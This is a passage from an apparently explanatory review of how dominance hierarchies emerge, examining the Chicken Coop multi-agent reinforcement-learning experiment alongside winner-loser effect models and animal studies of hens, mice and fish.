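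| Rank | Opponents dominated | Average payoff per round | Compared with the mixed equilibrium | Compared with everyone yielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | +5.77 | +5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 | +4.37 | +3.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.2 | +2.97 | +2.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 | +1.57 | +0.8 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.6 | +0.17 | −0.6 |
| 6 | 0 | −2 | −1.23 | −2 |

The mean is 1.5. Five of the six agents do better than they would if everyone played the mixed equilibrium, though the fifth only barely. The bottom agent does worse. If everyone always yielded, the top four would lose and the bottom two would gain, but this arrangement would not last, because each agent could earn 5 by escalating.

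The bottom agent cannot improve its position by resisting a single opponent unless that opponent learns to yield. If it always escalated against one superior, it would earn −10 instead of −2 in those meetings, and its average would fall from −2 to −3.6. If the superior then learned to yield, the bottom agent would earn 5 in those meetings.

The high mean results partly from Rachum and colleagues' choice of payoffs. A pair earns 3 in total when one agent escalates and the other yields, 0 when both yield and −20 when both escalate, so the group does best when every pair is unequal. Three agents that dominate each other in a cycle earn the same total as three in a linear hierarchy, so the group's payoffs give no reason to expect cycles to be rare.

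Taking turns would also bring a mean of 1.5, and every agent would earn it. But an agent in Chicken Coop observes only which opponent it faces. It has no signal, such as a traffic light, and no memory of the last meeting to tell it whose turn it is. The agents might well have found a fairer arrangement if they had been able to observe more, so the experiment shows that they can form a hierarchy when they have little else to coordinate by, not that they would prefer one.

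### The Chicken Coop experiment

Rachum and colleagues trained 300 groups of six agents. In each episode, the simulation randomly split a group into three pairs, and each pair played one round of Chicken. Each agent had its own neural network and learned only from games within its group.

The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, whereas a deep Q-network estimates the value of each action. PPO makes actions that earned more than expected more likely and the others less likely, and it limits how far a single update can move the policy. The networks were updated after every 512 episodes, during which each agent met each of its five opponents about a hundred times. With so few meetings, two agents that each have a 50% chance of escalating will often differ by several percentage points in how often they escalate, which is enough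 for a split to start from.

Each episode lasted only one round, so an agent's choice had no effect on any later reward that the algorithm counted, and the discount factor of 0.99 made no difference. An agent therefore could not learn to accept a loss from fighting now in return for a better rank later, as a patient agent in Gathering could learn to spend time aiming. It could only learn which action earned more reward against a particular opponent's current behavior.

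Rachum and colleagues count one agent as dominant over another only if its escalation rate is more than 55 percentage points higher (η = 0.55). Two agents at the mixed equilibrium would escalate at the same rate.

In a shorter version of the study, Rachum and colleagues report that all 300 groups moved away from the mixed equilibrium and converged to a hierarchy. An agent's overall escalation rate tended towards one of six evenly spaced levels, depending on how many of the others it dominated. An agent that dominated three of its five opponents escalated in about three-fifths of its rounds, because it almost always escalated against those three and almost always yielded to the other two.

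Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible hierarchies. The 300 groups formed 248 different ones, 17 of which contained cycles. Most of the 248 appeared in only one group, and none appeared in more than three. Each group settled firmly on its own hierarchy, but the same agent could be at the top in one group and at the bottom in another.

A rough calculation suggests that the agents' ranks were close to random. Six agents can be ranked in 720 ways. If 17 of the groups had cycles and each of the other 283 settled into one of the 720 orders at random, there should be about 234 different linear hierarchies. Rachum and colleagues found 231. If the agents' identifying numbers had given some of them an advantage, the same orders should have come up more often.

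Theory predicts that each pair of agents will split into a dominant and a subordinate, so it is not very surprising that dominance relationships formed. The experiment shows that this also happens with ordinary neural networks and noisy data. The lack of cycles is more surprising, because only about 2% of hierarchies would be linear if each of the 15 pairs split independently. Something must link an agent's contests with different opponents, as winner and loser effects do in animals.

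The result depends on the payoffs and on how the agents learn. If two escalating agents lost only 1 each instead of 10, yielding would never be the better reply, and the same agents should all learn to fight. Rachum and colleagues deliberately used a single algorithm to avoid confusing its effects with those of others, and they leave other algorithms to later work. Their further experiments indicate that agents need to recognise their opponents and that trained agents can pass a hierarchy on to untrained ones.

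In preliminary runs with higher learning rates, the hierarchies were unstable. An agent would hold one rank for many updates, then settle into another. Rachum and colleagues compare this to rank changes in animals, but the causes may differ. Masure and Allee's cockerel BR fell from near the top after a lost fight, an eye injury and two weeks away. An agent with a high learning rate may change rank because each update moves its policy too far.

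### Comparisons with hens and mice

Rachum and colleagues compared their agents with 14 groups of four white Leghorn hens that Ivan Chase and colleagues had watched for two days. Rachum's team plotted the average aggressiveness of the hens at each rank, and did the same for the agents in groups that had formed linear hierarchies. In both plots, individuals tended to keep their places, whether high or low.

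This comparison is weak evidence that hens and agents form hierarchies in the same way. It was made by eye, between groups of different sizes, and Rachum and colleagues acknowledge considerable differences in method. They also left out the groups of agents whose hierarchies had cycles. Sorting individuals by rank before averaging almost guarantees that the lines will appear in rank order, whatever produced the ranking. Differences in strength could keep hens in their places, but they cannot explain the ranks of agents that have no bodies and all have the same payoffs.

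Among both mice and simulated agents, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be tied in a cycle. Cait Williamson and colleagues had observed 20 groups of 12 male mice for 22 days. Rachum and colleagues trained 30 groups of 12 agents and calculated how often each rank was held by a single individual rather than by several tied in a cycle.

For the comparison with mice, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues raised the learning rate fifteenfold, from 0.000002 in the main experiment to 0.00003, and they state that they did so to find the greatest similarity with the mice. Their published code, *Chicken Coop* (2024), includes the same rate in its command for the runs on cycles. Adjusting a model's setting to fit data usually improves the fit, so the match shows that some learning rate gives a pattern like that of the mice, not that the model predicted it.

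The pattern would also be expected in almost any nearly linear hierarchy. If a few individuals dominate others ranked slightly above them, an individual in the middle can be caught in a cycle with those just above or just below it, while the top and bottom individuals have neighbours in rank on only one side. The top and bottom individuals should therefore be tied less often, whether the ranking comes from learning, size or fixed rules like those in DomWorld.

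A stricter test would fit the learning rate to one set of mouse groups and use it to predict the cycles in another. It could also compare how hierarchies develop, such as how many fights a pair needs before one of them starts to yield, because models that produce similar final rankings may reach them quite differently.

### Leaders and followers with a shared goal

Agents can also take unequal roles when they aren't competing for anything. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, trained three agents to push a box past obstacles to a target. The agents got a reward of 1,000 when the box arrived, smaller rewards for pushing it and for bringing it closer, and penalties for collisions and for leaving the map.

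To find out which agent was leading, Chen and colleagues measured how much each agent's action would change if another agent's position or velocity changed slightly. An agent's score was its total influence on the other two minus their total influence on it, so the three scores always add up to zero. Chen and colleagues called agents with higher scores leaders and those with lower scores followers.

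Which agent led usually depended on the task. When the target was at the top left, agent 1, which started directly behind the box, led for the first 12 steps while the team pushed the box upwards. Agent 2, which started on the right, then led while the team turned the box left between two obstacles, and agent 1 led again on the final stretch. When Chen and colleagues moved the target to the top right, agent 3, on the left, led the turn instead.

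They then repeated the training with six different random starting networks in each of three layouts. In some runs the lead changed hands as before, and in others one agent led throughout. With the target at the top left, three of the six runs had a permanent leader, and it was agent 1 each time. Chance therefore affected whether the team had a permanent leader, but the leader was the agent with the best starting position. In Chicken Coop, where the agents have no positions, any of them could become dominant.

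Chen and colleagues also use a much less strict test for hierarchy than Chicken Coop does. They count any difference between two agents' scores, however small, as a hierarchy, so they would find one at almost any moment in almost any team. The runs in which one agent led throughout are better evidence of a lasting hierarchy than the presence of leaders and followers.

Even a permanent leader in the box task is not dominant over the others. A follower that adjusts to agent 1's movements helps to bring the box to the target and earns more reward, whereas a subordinate in Chicken Coop gives up something that its opponent then takes. The agents could in principle compete over the reward for pushing, because each must push the box itself to earn it. But Chen and colleagues measured whose movements the others responded to, which cannot show whether any agent gave up a chance to push because another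 would have punished it for trying.

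## Winner and loser effects, and why rankings come out linear

In Chicken Coop, each pair of agents had a reason to split into a dominant and a subordinate, but no pair had a reason to make its ranking consistent with those of other pairs. Only 720 of the 32,768 possible hierarchies of six agents are linear, so if a coin toss decided each pair, about seven groups in 300 would be linear. Yet cycles were rare in the groups that Rachum and colleagues trained.

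Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk (2022), in *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure*, note that groups of up to ten mammals, fish, birds, crustaceans or insects also often have linear or nearly linear hierarchies. If coin tosses decided the contests, a group of ten would rarely have such a hierarchy. Any three animals would form a cycle in two of the eight possible outcomes of their three contests, so on average a quarter of all trios would be cyclic.

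| Group size | Pairs | Chance that coin tosses give a linear hierarchy | Average number of cyclic trios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 37.5% | 1 |
| 6 | 15 | 2.2% | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | about 1 in 9.7 million | 30 |

Shizuka and McDonald examined trios in 172 animal groups. They found that trios with a clear first, second and third were more common than expected and that cycles were the rarest pattern, according to *Winner-loser effects improve social network efficiency between competitors* (Hermanussen, Dammhahn and colleagues, 2023).

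Biologists have long had two explanations for linear rankings, which Chase and Lindquist (2016) compare in *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*. The hierarchy may reflect differences in fighting ability that existed before the animals met, or the contests may create it, because each win or loss changes an animal's chances in the next one. H. G. Landau modelled both explanations in two 1951 papers.

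### Differences in fighting ability

If the stronger of two animals always won, ranking the animals by strength would give their hierarchy, and there could be no cycles. Differences in strength explain linear rankings less well if the weaker animal sometimes wins. Many models give an animal a chance of winning equal to its share of the pair's combined fighting ability. If three animals have abilities of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 and each pair fights once, the strongest beats the weakest only 55% of the time, and the three form a cycle 24.8% of the time, compared with 25% if coin tosses decided the fights. Even if each animal is twice as strong as the next, they form a cycle about 18% of the time.

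Ability counts for more if the animals fight repeatedly and the one with more wins becomes dominant. But two animals of almost equal ability would have to fight a very large number of times to show which is better. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk report Chase and Lindquist's argument that this problem gets worse in larger groups, where more animals have abilities close to the average.

Ability is also hard to judge from an animal's body. Kura, Broom and Kandler (2016), in *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation*, cite one study in which the bigger animals lost 30% of their fights. They also describe Landau's main result, that simulated hierarchies resembled natural ones only when contests depended on past results as well as inherent ability.

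Ivan Chase, Craig Tovey and colleagues tested the explanation in 2002 with groups of four cichlids. They let each group form a hierarchy, separated the fish for two weeks and then reassembled the group. If fixed differences determined rank, each group should have formed the same hierarchy again, but only about a quarter of them did.

Four fish can be ranked in 24 ways, so if ranks had been redrawn at random, only about 4% of the groups would have repeated their order. Differences between the fish therefore affected the order but did not fully determine it. Some fish's physical condition may also have changed in two weeks, which would change the order even if ability determined it. Chase, Tovey and colleagues concluded that fish must also interact as a group for linear hierarchies to be as common as they are.

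### Why a single score prevents cycles

The second explanation relies on winner and loser effects. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, count a change in an animal's chances as one of these effects only if it applies against opponents the animal has not met before. So a hen that keeps yielding to the hen that beat her shows neither effect, because she may simply remember that opponent. They describe the effects as common but not universal. According to van Haeringen and Hemelrijk, most of the evidence comes from experiments on isolated pairs, though a study of wild baboons found signs of the effects in a whole group.

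Eric Bonabeau and colleagues built one of the best-known models of this kind in 1996. Pósfai and D'Souza (2018), in *Talent and experience shape competitive social hierarchies*, restate it. Each animal has a score, x, which starts at zero. In each round the animals meet in random pairs, and the chance that animal i beats animal j is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(xᵢ − xⱼ))).

With equal scores, Q is one half. The larger β is, the more a lead in score matters. The winner's score goes up by δ, and then every score shrinks by a fraction μ to represent forgetting.

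Feedback widens the gap between the animals, and forgetting narrows it. Suppose one animal in a pair has a small lead, d. It wins slightly more than half of the fights, which adds about δβd/2 to its lead in each round on average, while forgetting removes μd. The lead therefore grows if μ/(δβ) is less than one half and disappears if it is more. When this ratio is 0.4, the leader ends up winning about 86% of the fights, and when it is 0.2, more than 99%.

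This explains how two animals become unequal. The ranking comes out linear because each animal takes the same score into every contest. If Ada's score is higher than Bess's, and Bess's is higher than Cleo's, then Ada's is higher than Cleo's. Luck in individual fights can still produce a cycle, even though the scores can't form one. The same reasoning applies to fighting ability, which is also a single number. But unlike fixed differences in ability, a trivial early lead in score can grow into a large one through feedback.

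Pósfai and D'Souza added a fixed talent to each animal's score. When feedback is strong enough, a pair of unequal talent has two stable outcomes, one with the more talented animal on top and one where the less talented animal stays on top because of its past wins. Strong feedback also makes relationships firmer, so their model has a trade-off between firm relationships and ranking the most talented animals highest.

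Two weeks' absence alone could have lowered the rank of Masure and Allee's cockerel BR through forgetting. In Bonabeau's model, a bird that stops fighting gradually loses its score, and in Pósfai and D'Souza's, each newcomer starts at zero, at the bottom of the group.

### Equal competitors drawing tokens

Hermanussen and colleagues used a simulation to show how much feedback from past results can, by itself, affect who wins. Twelve competitors started with the same number of tokens. In each contest, two competitors put their tokens into an urn, and the simulation drew two tokens. If both belonged to the same competitor, that competitor won, and otherwise the contest was a tie. In one version, past results had no effect, so each side had a one-in-four chance of winning every contest. In another, competitors gained a token for later contests each time they won and lost one each time they lost.

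Each pair met once per season, for up to 30 seasons. Without feedback, wins stayed random and a few cycles kept appearing. With feedback, cycles almost disappeared. When the competitors' tokens reflected only their last five contests, the result was in between, as Bonabeau's forgetting term would suggest.

However, a group with few cycles does not always have a complete ranking. In this game a few competitors collected many tokens while the rest lost theirs, and anyone who ran out left the game. In a network of 400 competitors that fought only their neighbours, trios with a clear first, second and third also disappeared. The most common pattern was one winner that had beaten two others with no settled relationship between them. Counting cycles would make this network look like an orderly hierarchy, although most of its members have no rank relative to one another.

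### Winner effects without loser effects

Lee Dugatkin separated the two effects in a 1997 model with four animals. Kura and colleagues describe it and build on it. An animal compares its own fighting ability, F, with its opponent's. It fights if

own F / opponent's F ≥ θ,

and otherwise retreats, so a low threshold θ makes an animal bold. If both fight, each wins with a probability equal to its share of their combined ability. The winner's ability is then multiplied by 1 + V and the loser's by 1 − C. Setting C to zero leaves only a winner effect, and setting V to zero leaves only a loser effect.

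In the first version of Dugatkin's model, animals tracked their own changing ability but had no information about their opponents after the start. With only a winner effect, the hierarchies were linear regardless of the effect's strength. With only a loser effect, just the top animal had a clear rank. With both effects, the top animal had a clear rank, and sometimes the second did too.

This is probably because animals must keep fighting to sort themselves into ranks. If θ = 1 and C = 0.1, an animal that has lost once rates itself at 0.9, assumes that its next opponent is still at 1, and retreats. In Dugatkin's model, a retreat lowers an animal's rating as much as a defeat does. Without a winner effect, nothing raises the rating again, so the animal retreats from everyone. When two such animals meet, both retreat, and neither can come out ahead. With only a winner effect, no animal's rating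 falls, so every meeting is a fight and the results separate the animals.

The uncertainty about the bottom ranks depends on what the animals can observe. In a later version by Dugatkin and Dugatkin, each animal could estimate its opponent's current ability, and the hierarchies were linear even when the estimates were too high or too low. Kura and colleagues report that, in their earlier study, a little information about the opponent's current ability was enough.

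Kura and colleagues then let each animal have its own threshold, θ. For two animals that start out equal, the ratio of abilities depends only on how many more fights one has lost than won. With V and C both at 0.1, each extra loss multiplies the loser's relative ability by 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. An animal with θ = 0.5 therefore retreats once it has lost four more fights than it has won. They found that a single best threshold evolved in each setting. With that threshold the hierarchy formed quickly, and after that, two animals never both fought when they met.

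The loser in Kura and colleagues' model stops fighting, which matches Drews's definition of dominance better than Bonabeau's model does. In Bonabeau's model, every meeting is a contest that someone wins, and the lower-ranked animal never learns to give way.

### Three fights in DomWorld

DomWorld, Hemelrijk's simulation of grouping agents, gives each agent a dominance value, DOM, which stands for its fighting power. In the version that van Haeringen and Hemelrijk used, an agent always attacks another that comes into its personal space. Its chance of winning is

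DOMᵢ / (DOMᵢ + DOMⱼ).

The agents then exchange points. The winner gains, and the loser gives up,

(1 − the winner's chance of winning) × StepDom,

where StepDom sets how intense the aggression is. An expected win moves few points and an upset moves many.

Suppose agents A and B both start at 20, an illustrative figure, and StepDom is 9, as in the 2022 study. A wins the first two fights and B wins the third.

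| Fight | A's chance beforehand | Winner | Points moved | A afterwards | B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A | 4.5 | 24.5 | 15.5 |
| 2 | 61% | A | 3.5 | 28.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 70% | B | 6.3 | 21.7 | 18.3 |

B's upset win in the third fight erases most of the points A gained from its two wins and lowers A's chance of winning a fourth fight to 54%. If A had won instead, it would have gained only 2.7 points and its chance would have risen to 77%.

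One pair's results also affect fights with a third agent, C, which has not fought yet and still has 20 points. After A's first two wins, A would beat C 58% of the time, and B would beat C only 38% of the time. This is a winner effect for A and a loser effect for B, since neither has met C. These effects also make a cycle less likely. If A has become dominant over B, a cycle requires B to beat C and C to beat A. Both would happen 25% of the time if each fight were a coin toss, but they happen only about 13% of the time with these scores, updated after each fight.

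### Comparing DomWorld with hens

Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk compared DomWorld with small groups of hens that Lindquist and Chase had analysed. They simulated 14 groups of four agents, with 518 interactions in each group, to match the hen data. When all six pairs of hens in a group had a relationship, the hierarchy was linear after about 98% of interactions. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk raised StepDom until DomWorld reached the same figure, so the match in linearity results from tuning and is not a prediction.

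They also ran two reduced versions of the model. In one, agents had no positions in space and met at random. In the other, the scores were fixed at their final values from runs of the full model.

| Measure | Full model | No space | Fixed scores | Hens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear hierarchies | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | about 0.98 |
| Fights that reversed the previous result in a pair | 3.9% | 7.8% | 8.5% | about 2% |
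| Fights in an unbroken run of one agent beating the same opponent | 52% | 28% | 48% | about 49% |

All three versions are far above the 37.5% that coin tosses would give in groups of four, so linearity barely distinguishes them. The fixed-score version reaches 0.96 with no winner or loser effect during the run. Large fixed differences are therefore enough for a linear hierarchy. But feedback in the full model created those differences, so agents that start equal may still need it.

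Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk argue that space helps because losers flee to the edge of the group and mostly meet others of similar rank. Their table supports the claim that space helps keep relationships firm, since reversals within pairs doubled without it. But the hierarchy was slightly more linear without space, which undercuts their stronger claim that space is essential for a highly linear hierarchy.

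The order in which hens fight is harder to reproduce. A hen may peck the same victim about 120 times in a row, whereas the longest such run in DomWorld was 17 fights. About half of the hens' reversals came in the first 60 interactions, compared with 9% in the model. A hen attacked by a former subordinate usually hit back at once, which DomWorld agents did not do. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk suggest that some of these differences arose because the cage kept a beaten hen from getting away and because one DomWorld fight represents many pecks.

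### Data that simple models fail to fit

Lindquist and Chase drew a stronger conclusion from the same hens. They wrote mathematical versions of Bonabeau's model, Dugatkin's model and DomWorld, found that none reproduced the hens' linear hierarchies, and proposed that hens are aware of the hierarchy and work to keep it linear. One way to do this is transitive inference. For example, a hen that has lost to Bess and sees Ada beat Bess can conclude that she would lose to Ada.

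Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk object that Lindquist and Chase left out the space in DomWorld. That omission can't fully explain the failure, though, because van Haeringen and Hemelrijk's own version without space was 99% linear. The higher StepDom may matter more. It therefore remains open whether hens need transitive inference. An animal that can infer a missing relationship in a laboratory task does not necessarily do so in its own group. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk cite a study in which tree shrews and rats, species that had passed such tasks, failed when the task involved social partners.

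Another mismatch is in whom animals attack. Hobson, Mønster and DeDeo (2018), in *Aggression heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies*, analysed the same kind of data on 172 groups from 85 species. In 77% of the groups, animals seemed to attack anyone ranked below them. In 13% they concentrated on those just below, and in 9% on those far below.

Hobson and colleagues then simulated groups of ten in which each animal knew only its own record of wins and losses and could not tell its opponents apart. Most of these groups formed a hierarchy and followed the simple pattern of attacking lower-ranked animals. With realistic effect strengths, and excluding simulated groups very unlike the real ones, the two selective patterns each appeared in fewer than 3% of groups. Winner and loser effects alone can thus produce a ranking, but they don't seem enough to explain the selective patterns found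 in about a fifth of the animal groups, which probably also require information about the opponent's rank.

### A past win as a convention

Winner and loser effects might exist because a past win is evidence of strength, but they can also arise among equally strong animals. Van Doorn, Hengeveld and Weissing showed in a 2003 model that such animals can use the result of an earlier fight as an arbitrary convention for deciding who gives way.

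The payoffs of Chicken Coop show why such a convention holds. Suppose two equally matched animals both remember who won their last fight, and the winner always escalates while the loser always yields. This is one of the game's two unequal equilibria, so neither animal can gain by breaking the rule alone, even though the old result doesn't predict who would win now.

The opposite rule, in which the previous loser escalates and the previous winner yields, is the other unequal equilibrium and is just as stable. Van Doorn and colleagues' model also had an equilibrium in which the loser becomes dominant. This would be strange in nature, since an animal would then want to lose its first fight. Real animals also differ in strength, so a past winner is more often the better fighter, and a rule that favours past losers would send weaker animals into fights with stronger ones. That may be why the rule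 favouring past winners is the familiar one.

A convention based only on a pair's own fights would not explain linearity, because the outcome in one pair would not affect any other pair. The convention would also have to count wins against other opponents. If every animal yielded to any opponent with a better overall record, the hierarchy would be linear even if the records were unrelated to strength, because they would rank all the animals on a single scale.

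### Generalisation across opponents in Chicken Coop

In the models above, the programmer writes winner and loser effects into the rules. Rachum and colleagues wrote no such rule for their agents. They name these effects among the mechanisms that connect relationships in animal groups, but they did not measure whether their agents have them. A plausible explanation is that the neural networks produce the effects themselves, but this is an inference from how such networks learn, and no experiment in Chicken Coop has established it.

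An agent uses one network for all of its opponents, so what it learns against one can generalise to the others. When it learns that escalating against B increases its reward, the update changes weights that also affect its behaviour towards C, D, E and F. It may therefore escalate a little more against all of them, which would be a winner effect. When it learns to yield to B, it may also yield a little more to the others, which would be a loser effect.

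A small extension of the learning rule for two players shows why this would discourage cycles. In that rule, an agent's escalation rate against B changes at each step by η(5 − 13q), where q is B's escalation rate against the agent. Now suppose that a fraction c of what the agent learns from each opponent carries over to each of the others. Its escalation rate against B then changes by

η × [(5 − 13q) + c × (the sum of 5 − 13q over its other opponents)],

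where each opponent has its own q.

Small early differences between agents have two parts. In the ranking part, some agents are more aggressive than others towards everyone, so A leads B, B leads C, and A leads C by the sum of the two gaps. In the cyclic part, A leads B, B leads C and C leads A. Without generalisation, both parts grow at the same rate, 13% per step when η is 0.01, and chance determines each pair's roles separately.

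With six agents and c = 0.2, the ranking part grows by about 17% per step and the cyclic part by about 10%. After 20 steps, the ranking part is about 23 times its initial size and the cyclic part about seven times. The ranking part grows faster because an agent's generally high aggression succeeds against several opponents at once, and what it learns from each strengthens what it learns from the others. In a cycle, an agent learns to escalate from one opponent and to yield from another, and the two lessons partly cancel. A few cycles would still survive when the chance differences at the start happened to be strongly cyclic, as in the 17 hierarchies that contained cycles.

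These growth rates hold only while all the agents are near the mixed equilibrium, and c is invented, not measured. Real networks also generalise more between some opponents than others, and the amount changes during training.

Too much generalisation would destroy the hierarchy. If everything carried over (c = 1), an agent would treat all opponents alike, so it could not escalate against those below it and yield to those above it, the pattern seen in the middle-ranking agents in Chicken Coop. The agents would have to generalise enough early in training for a general ranking to form, and still tell their opponents apart later. A network's design and training determine this balance, whereas in animals evolution may have shaped it.

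The payoffs would then determine the lower ranks, which Dugatkin's loser effect left unclear. Two timid agents in Chicken Coop may both begin by yielding, but the advantage of escalating against an opponent that always yields is 5. As long as they still escalate occasionally, they learn that escalating against each other earns more reward, and one of them ends up dominant. Dugatkin's animals could not learn this, because an animal that retreated from everyone never discovered that its opponent would have retreated too.

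### How the network receives the opponent

How far an agent generalises depends partly on how its network receives the opponent's identity. Rachum and colleagues define the observation as an index between 0 and 5, but they do not state in their description of the method how that index enters the network.

With six separate inputs, one of which is switched on for each opponent, the network has separate first-layer weights for each opponent but shares everything after them, including the constant terms that shift its output whatever the input. What it learns against one opponent should therefore carry over about equally to the others.

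If the network receives the opponent's identity as a single number from 0 to 5, it has to treat the opponents as points on a line, so it would tend to behave similarly towards opponents with neighbouring numbers. An agent that escalates against opponents 1 and 3, for example, would probably escalate against 2 as well. This would make some rankings more likely than others. The 300 groups show little sign of this, since the same orders recurred about as often as chance would predict. This is only modest evidence against the single-number form, because it can't rule out a weak preference for some rankings.

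### Testing the explanation

The most direct test is to remove the generalisation. Each agent would store its learned values in a table with one entry per opponent, so that learning about B could not change what it had learned about C. PPO also learns to predict the reward to expect in each situation, and those predictions would need separate entries too. The published code, *Chicken Coop*, already has settings for the number of agents, the learning rate and the number of runs, so the main change would be to the network.

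If generalisation explains the lack of cycles, the 15 pairs should now settle independently, and only about seven of 300 groups should be linear. If most groups were still linear, something else would have to make the pairs' outcomes depend on one another. A result in between would suggest that generalisation is one cause among several.

The random starting weights are another possible cause, which could not be distinguished from generalisation using the table alone. Each agent has its own network, and some networks may escalate more than others against every opponent before any learning. Those agents would start with an advantage, so the hierarchy would partly reflect an order that existed before training. Giving all six agents identical starting weights would remove that advantage while leaving generalisation in place. If the hierarchies stayed linear, the order would have to come from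 learning.

A third experiment could test for winner and loser effects directly. The experimenter would record how often a partly trained agent escalates against C, train it for a while only against an opponent programmed always to yield, and then retest it against C. To meet Leimar and McNamara's full definition, the agent must never have faced C in training. A higher rate of escalation in the retest would be a winner effect. Training against an opponent that always escalates would test for a loser effect in the same way. Repeating the experiment at several stages of training would show whether the effects fade as the agent learns to tell its opponents apart.

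## Recognising opponents, punishing challenges and passing the ranking on

A middle-ranking agent in Chicken Coop has to escalate against the opponents below it and yield to those above it, so it needs to know which opponent it is facing. Rachum and colleagues tested how much this matters by showing each agent, in each episode, its opponent's true number with a fixed probability and a random number otherwise. They trained ten groups of six agents at each probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

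The more accurately the agents could identify their opponents, the more the two agents in each pair tended to differ in how often they escalated. Because the experimenters controlled the accuracy, this is good evidence that recognition helps cause dominance relationships.

Part of the effect would appear even if the noise did not disturb learning. If two neighbours in a linear hierarchy had perfect policies, so that one always escalated against the other and the other always yielded, 80% accuracy would shrink the gap between their escalation rates from 100 percentage points to about 83, because each would sometimes mistake the other for someone else. At 40% accuracy the gap would be about 50 points, below the 55 that Rachum and colleagues require for dominance. The agents also learn from mislabelled meetings, which should blur the policies themselves.

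### When all opponents look alike

An agent with zero recognition accuracy escalates at the same rate against everyone, so it cannot hold a middle rank. Such agents can still become unequal. With Chicken Coop's payoffs, six of them have a stable outcome in which two always escalate and four always yield. Each escalator gets 5 from four opponents and −10 from the other escalator, an average of 2 per round. Each yielder averages −0.8 and would average −1 if it switched to escalating. Eight of the 15 pairs count as dominance relationships, but the two escalators keep clashing, and the six pairs of yielders never settle who goes first. The group averages about 0.13 per agent per round, compared with 1.5 in a full hierarchy. The average gap in escalation rates can therefore be fairly large without any recognition, so counting complete hierarchies at each accuracy level would be a stricter test.

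Other information can replace recognition, as the animals' records of their own wins and losses did in the simulations by Hobson and colleagues. An agent in Chicken Coop has no such record and does not see its opponent's recent actions, which might also be enough for a ranking. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) trained agents that could cooperate or defect, and found that they relied less on an opponent's identity when they could see its last five or ten actions.

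In the same experiments, being able to identify opponents favoured defectors when agents saw only one past action. A defector gains as soon as it learns to exploit one opponent, while a cooperator must learn how to treat several before it is safe. Chicken Coop has a similar asymmetry, since an agent that finds one yielding opponent can start collecting 5 from it without knowing how to handle the other four.

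### Why challenges fail

Once a ranking exists, a subordinate could try to overturn it by escalating. If the dominant always escalates, the subordinate gets −10 for escalating and −2 for yielding. Yielding is still better if the dominant escalates in only 90% of their meetings, because the subordinate then averages −8.5 for escalating and −1.8 for yielding. Escalating is the better choice only if the dominant escalates less than 5/13 of the time.

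Rachum and colleagues describe this as a sanction and call every agent above the bottom rank an independent enforcer of the hierarchy. A dominant agent can enforce the hierarchy without wishing to punish. The two agents choose at the same time, so the dominant cannot know that a challenge is coming and escalates as it does in every other meeting with that subordinate. It learned to escalate because doing so against an opponent that yields brings a reward of 5, and the same habit hurts a subordinate that challenges it.

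A clash also hurts the dominant agent, which receives −10 instead of the usual 5. This is a loss of 15, compared with 8 for the subordinate. If challenges continued, the dominant agent would learn to yield, so the ranking lasts only if the challenger gives up first.

The simple two-player learning rule shows why it usually does. Suppose the dominant escalates 100% of the time, and the subordinate's rate jumps from 0% to 60%. Escalating is now worse than yielding by 2.8 per round for the dominant and by 8 for the subordinate, so the subordinate cuts back faster. With a step size of 0.01, the subordinate's rate is below 5/13 again after three steps, and the dominant's rate never falls below about 94%. If the dominant learned ten times as fast as the subordinate, however, it would be escalating less often than the subordinate after four steps, and the two would swap roles.

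A far-sighted subordinate might choose a long fight in order to swap roles. Swapping would bring it 7 more per meeting, so after losing 8 in each of 100 challenges, it would recover its losses in about 114 further meetings. The agents in Chicken Coop cannot make this trade because they learn only from single rounds. Rachum and colleagues suggest trying algorithms that take account of how the opponent learns. Such an agent might seek rank by teaching others to place it higher, even though it would still get no reward for rank itself.

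Enforcement also establishes dominance only if the opponent learns to yield. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) paired different kinds of simulated players in the game of Chicken. A simulated human with a brute-force strategy did well against learning opponents, which had to adapt to it. When two of these brute-force players met, they escalated permanently and both kept losing.

### Habit compared with deliberate punishment

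Punishment is harder to explain in most models of social norms, where it is a separate act that reduces the punisher's own payoff. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) explains that everyone benefits when somebody punishes rule-breakers, but each individual would rather leave the punishing to others, and the norm collapses if too few are willing to do it. The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed metanorms as a remedy, under which the group also punishes members who fail to punish.

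Chicken Coop avoids the problem because each dominant agent collects 5 from every subordinate that yields to it, so it has its own reason to keep escalating and gains nothing by leaving that to others. For the same reason, no agent enforces the ranking as a whole. If the third-ranked agent is dominant over the fifth, it will clash with the fifth when challenged, but it doesn't react when the fifth challenges the fourth, and it has no way of knowing that this happened.

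A clash in Chicken Coop is a narrow kind of sanction, because it only gives a numerical penalty to the two agents involved. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines sanctions as utterances or actions that convey approval or disapproval, and emphasises their effect on everyone who sees or hears about them. "Enforcement" fairly describes the effect of a clash on a challenger, but the word shouldn't be taken to mean that the group disapproves of anything.

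### Placing trained agents among newcomers

Rachum and colleagues also tested whether a ranking can persist after most of the agents that formed it are replaced. They trained ten groups of six agents until each group had settled on a hierarchy. They then kept K randomly chosen agents from each group and filled the other places with untrained ones. They repeated this 30 times per group for each K from 0 to 4, giving 300 new groups for each value of K. They trained the newcomers at ten times the learning rate of the main experiment.

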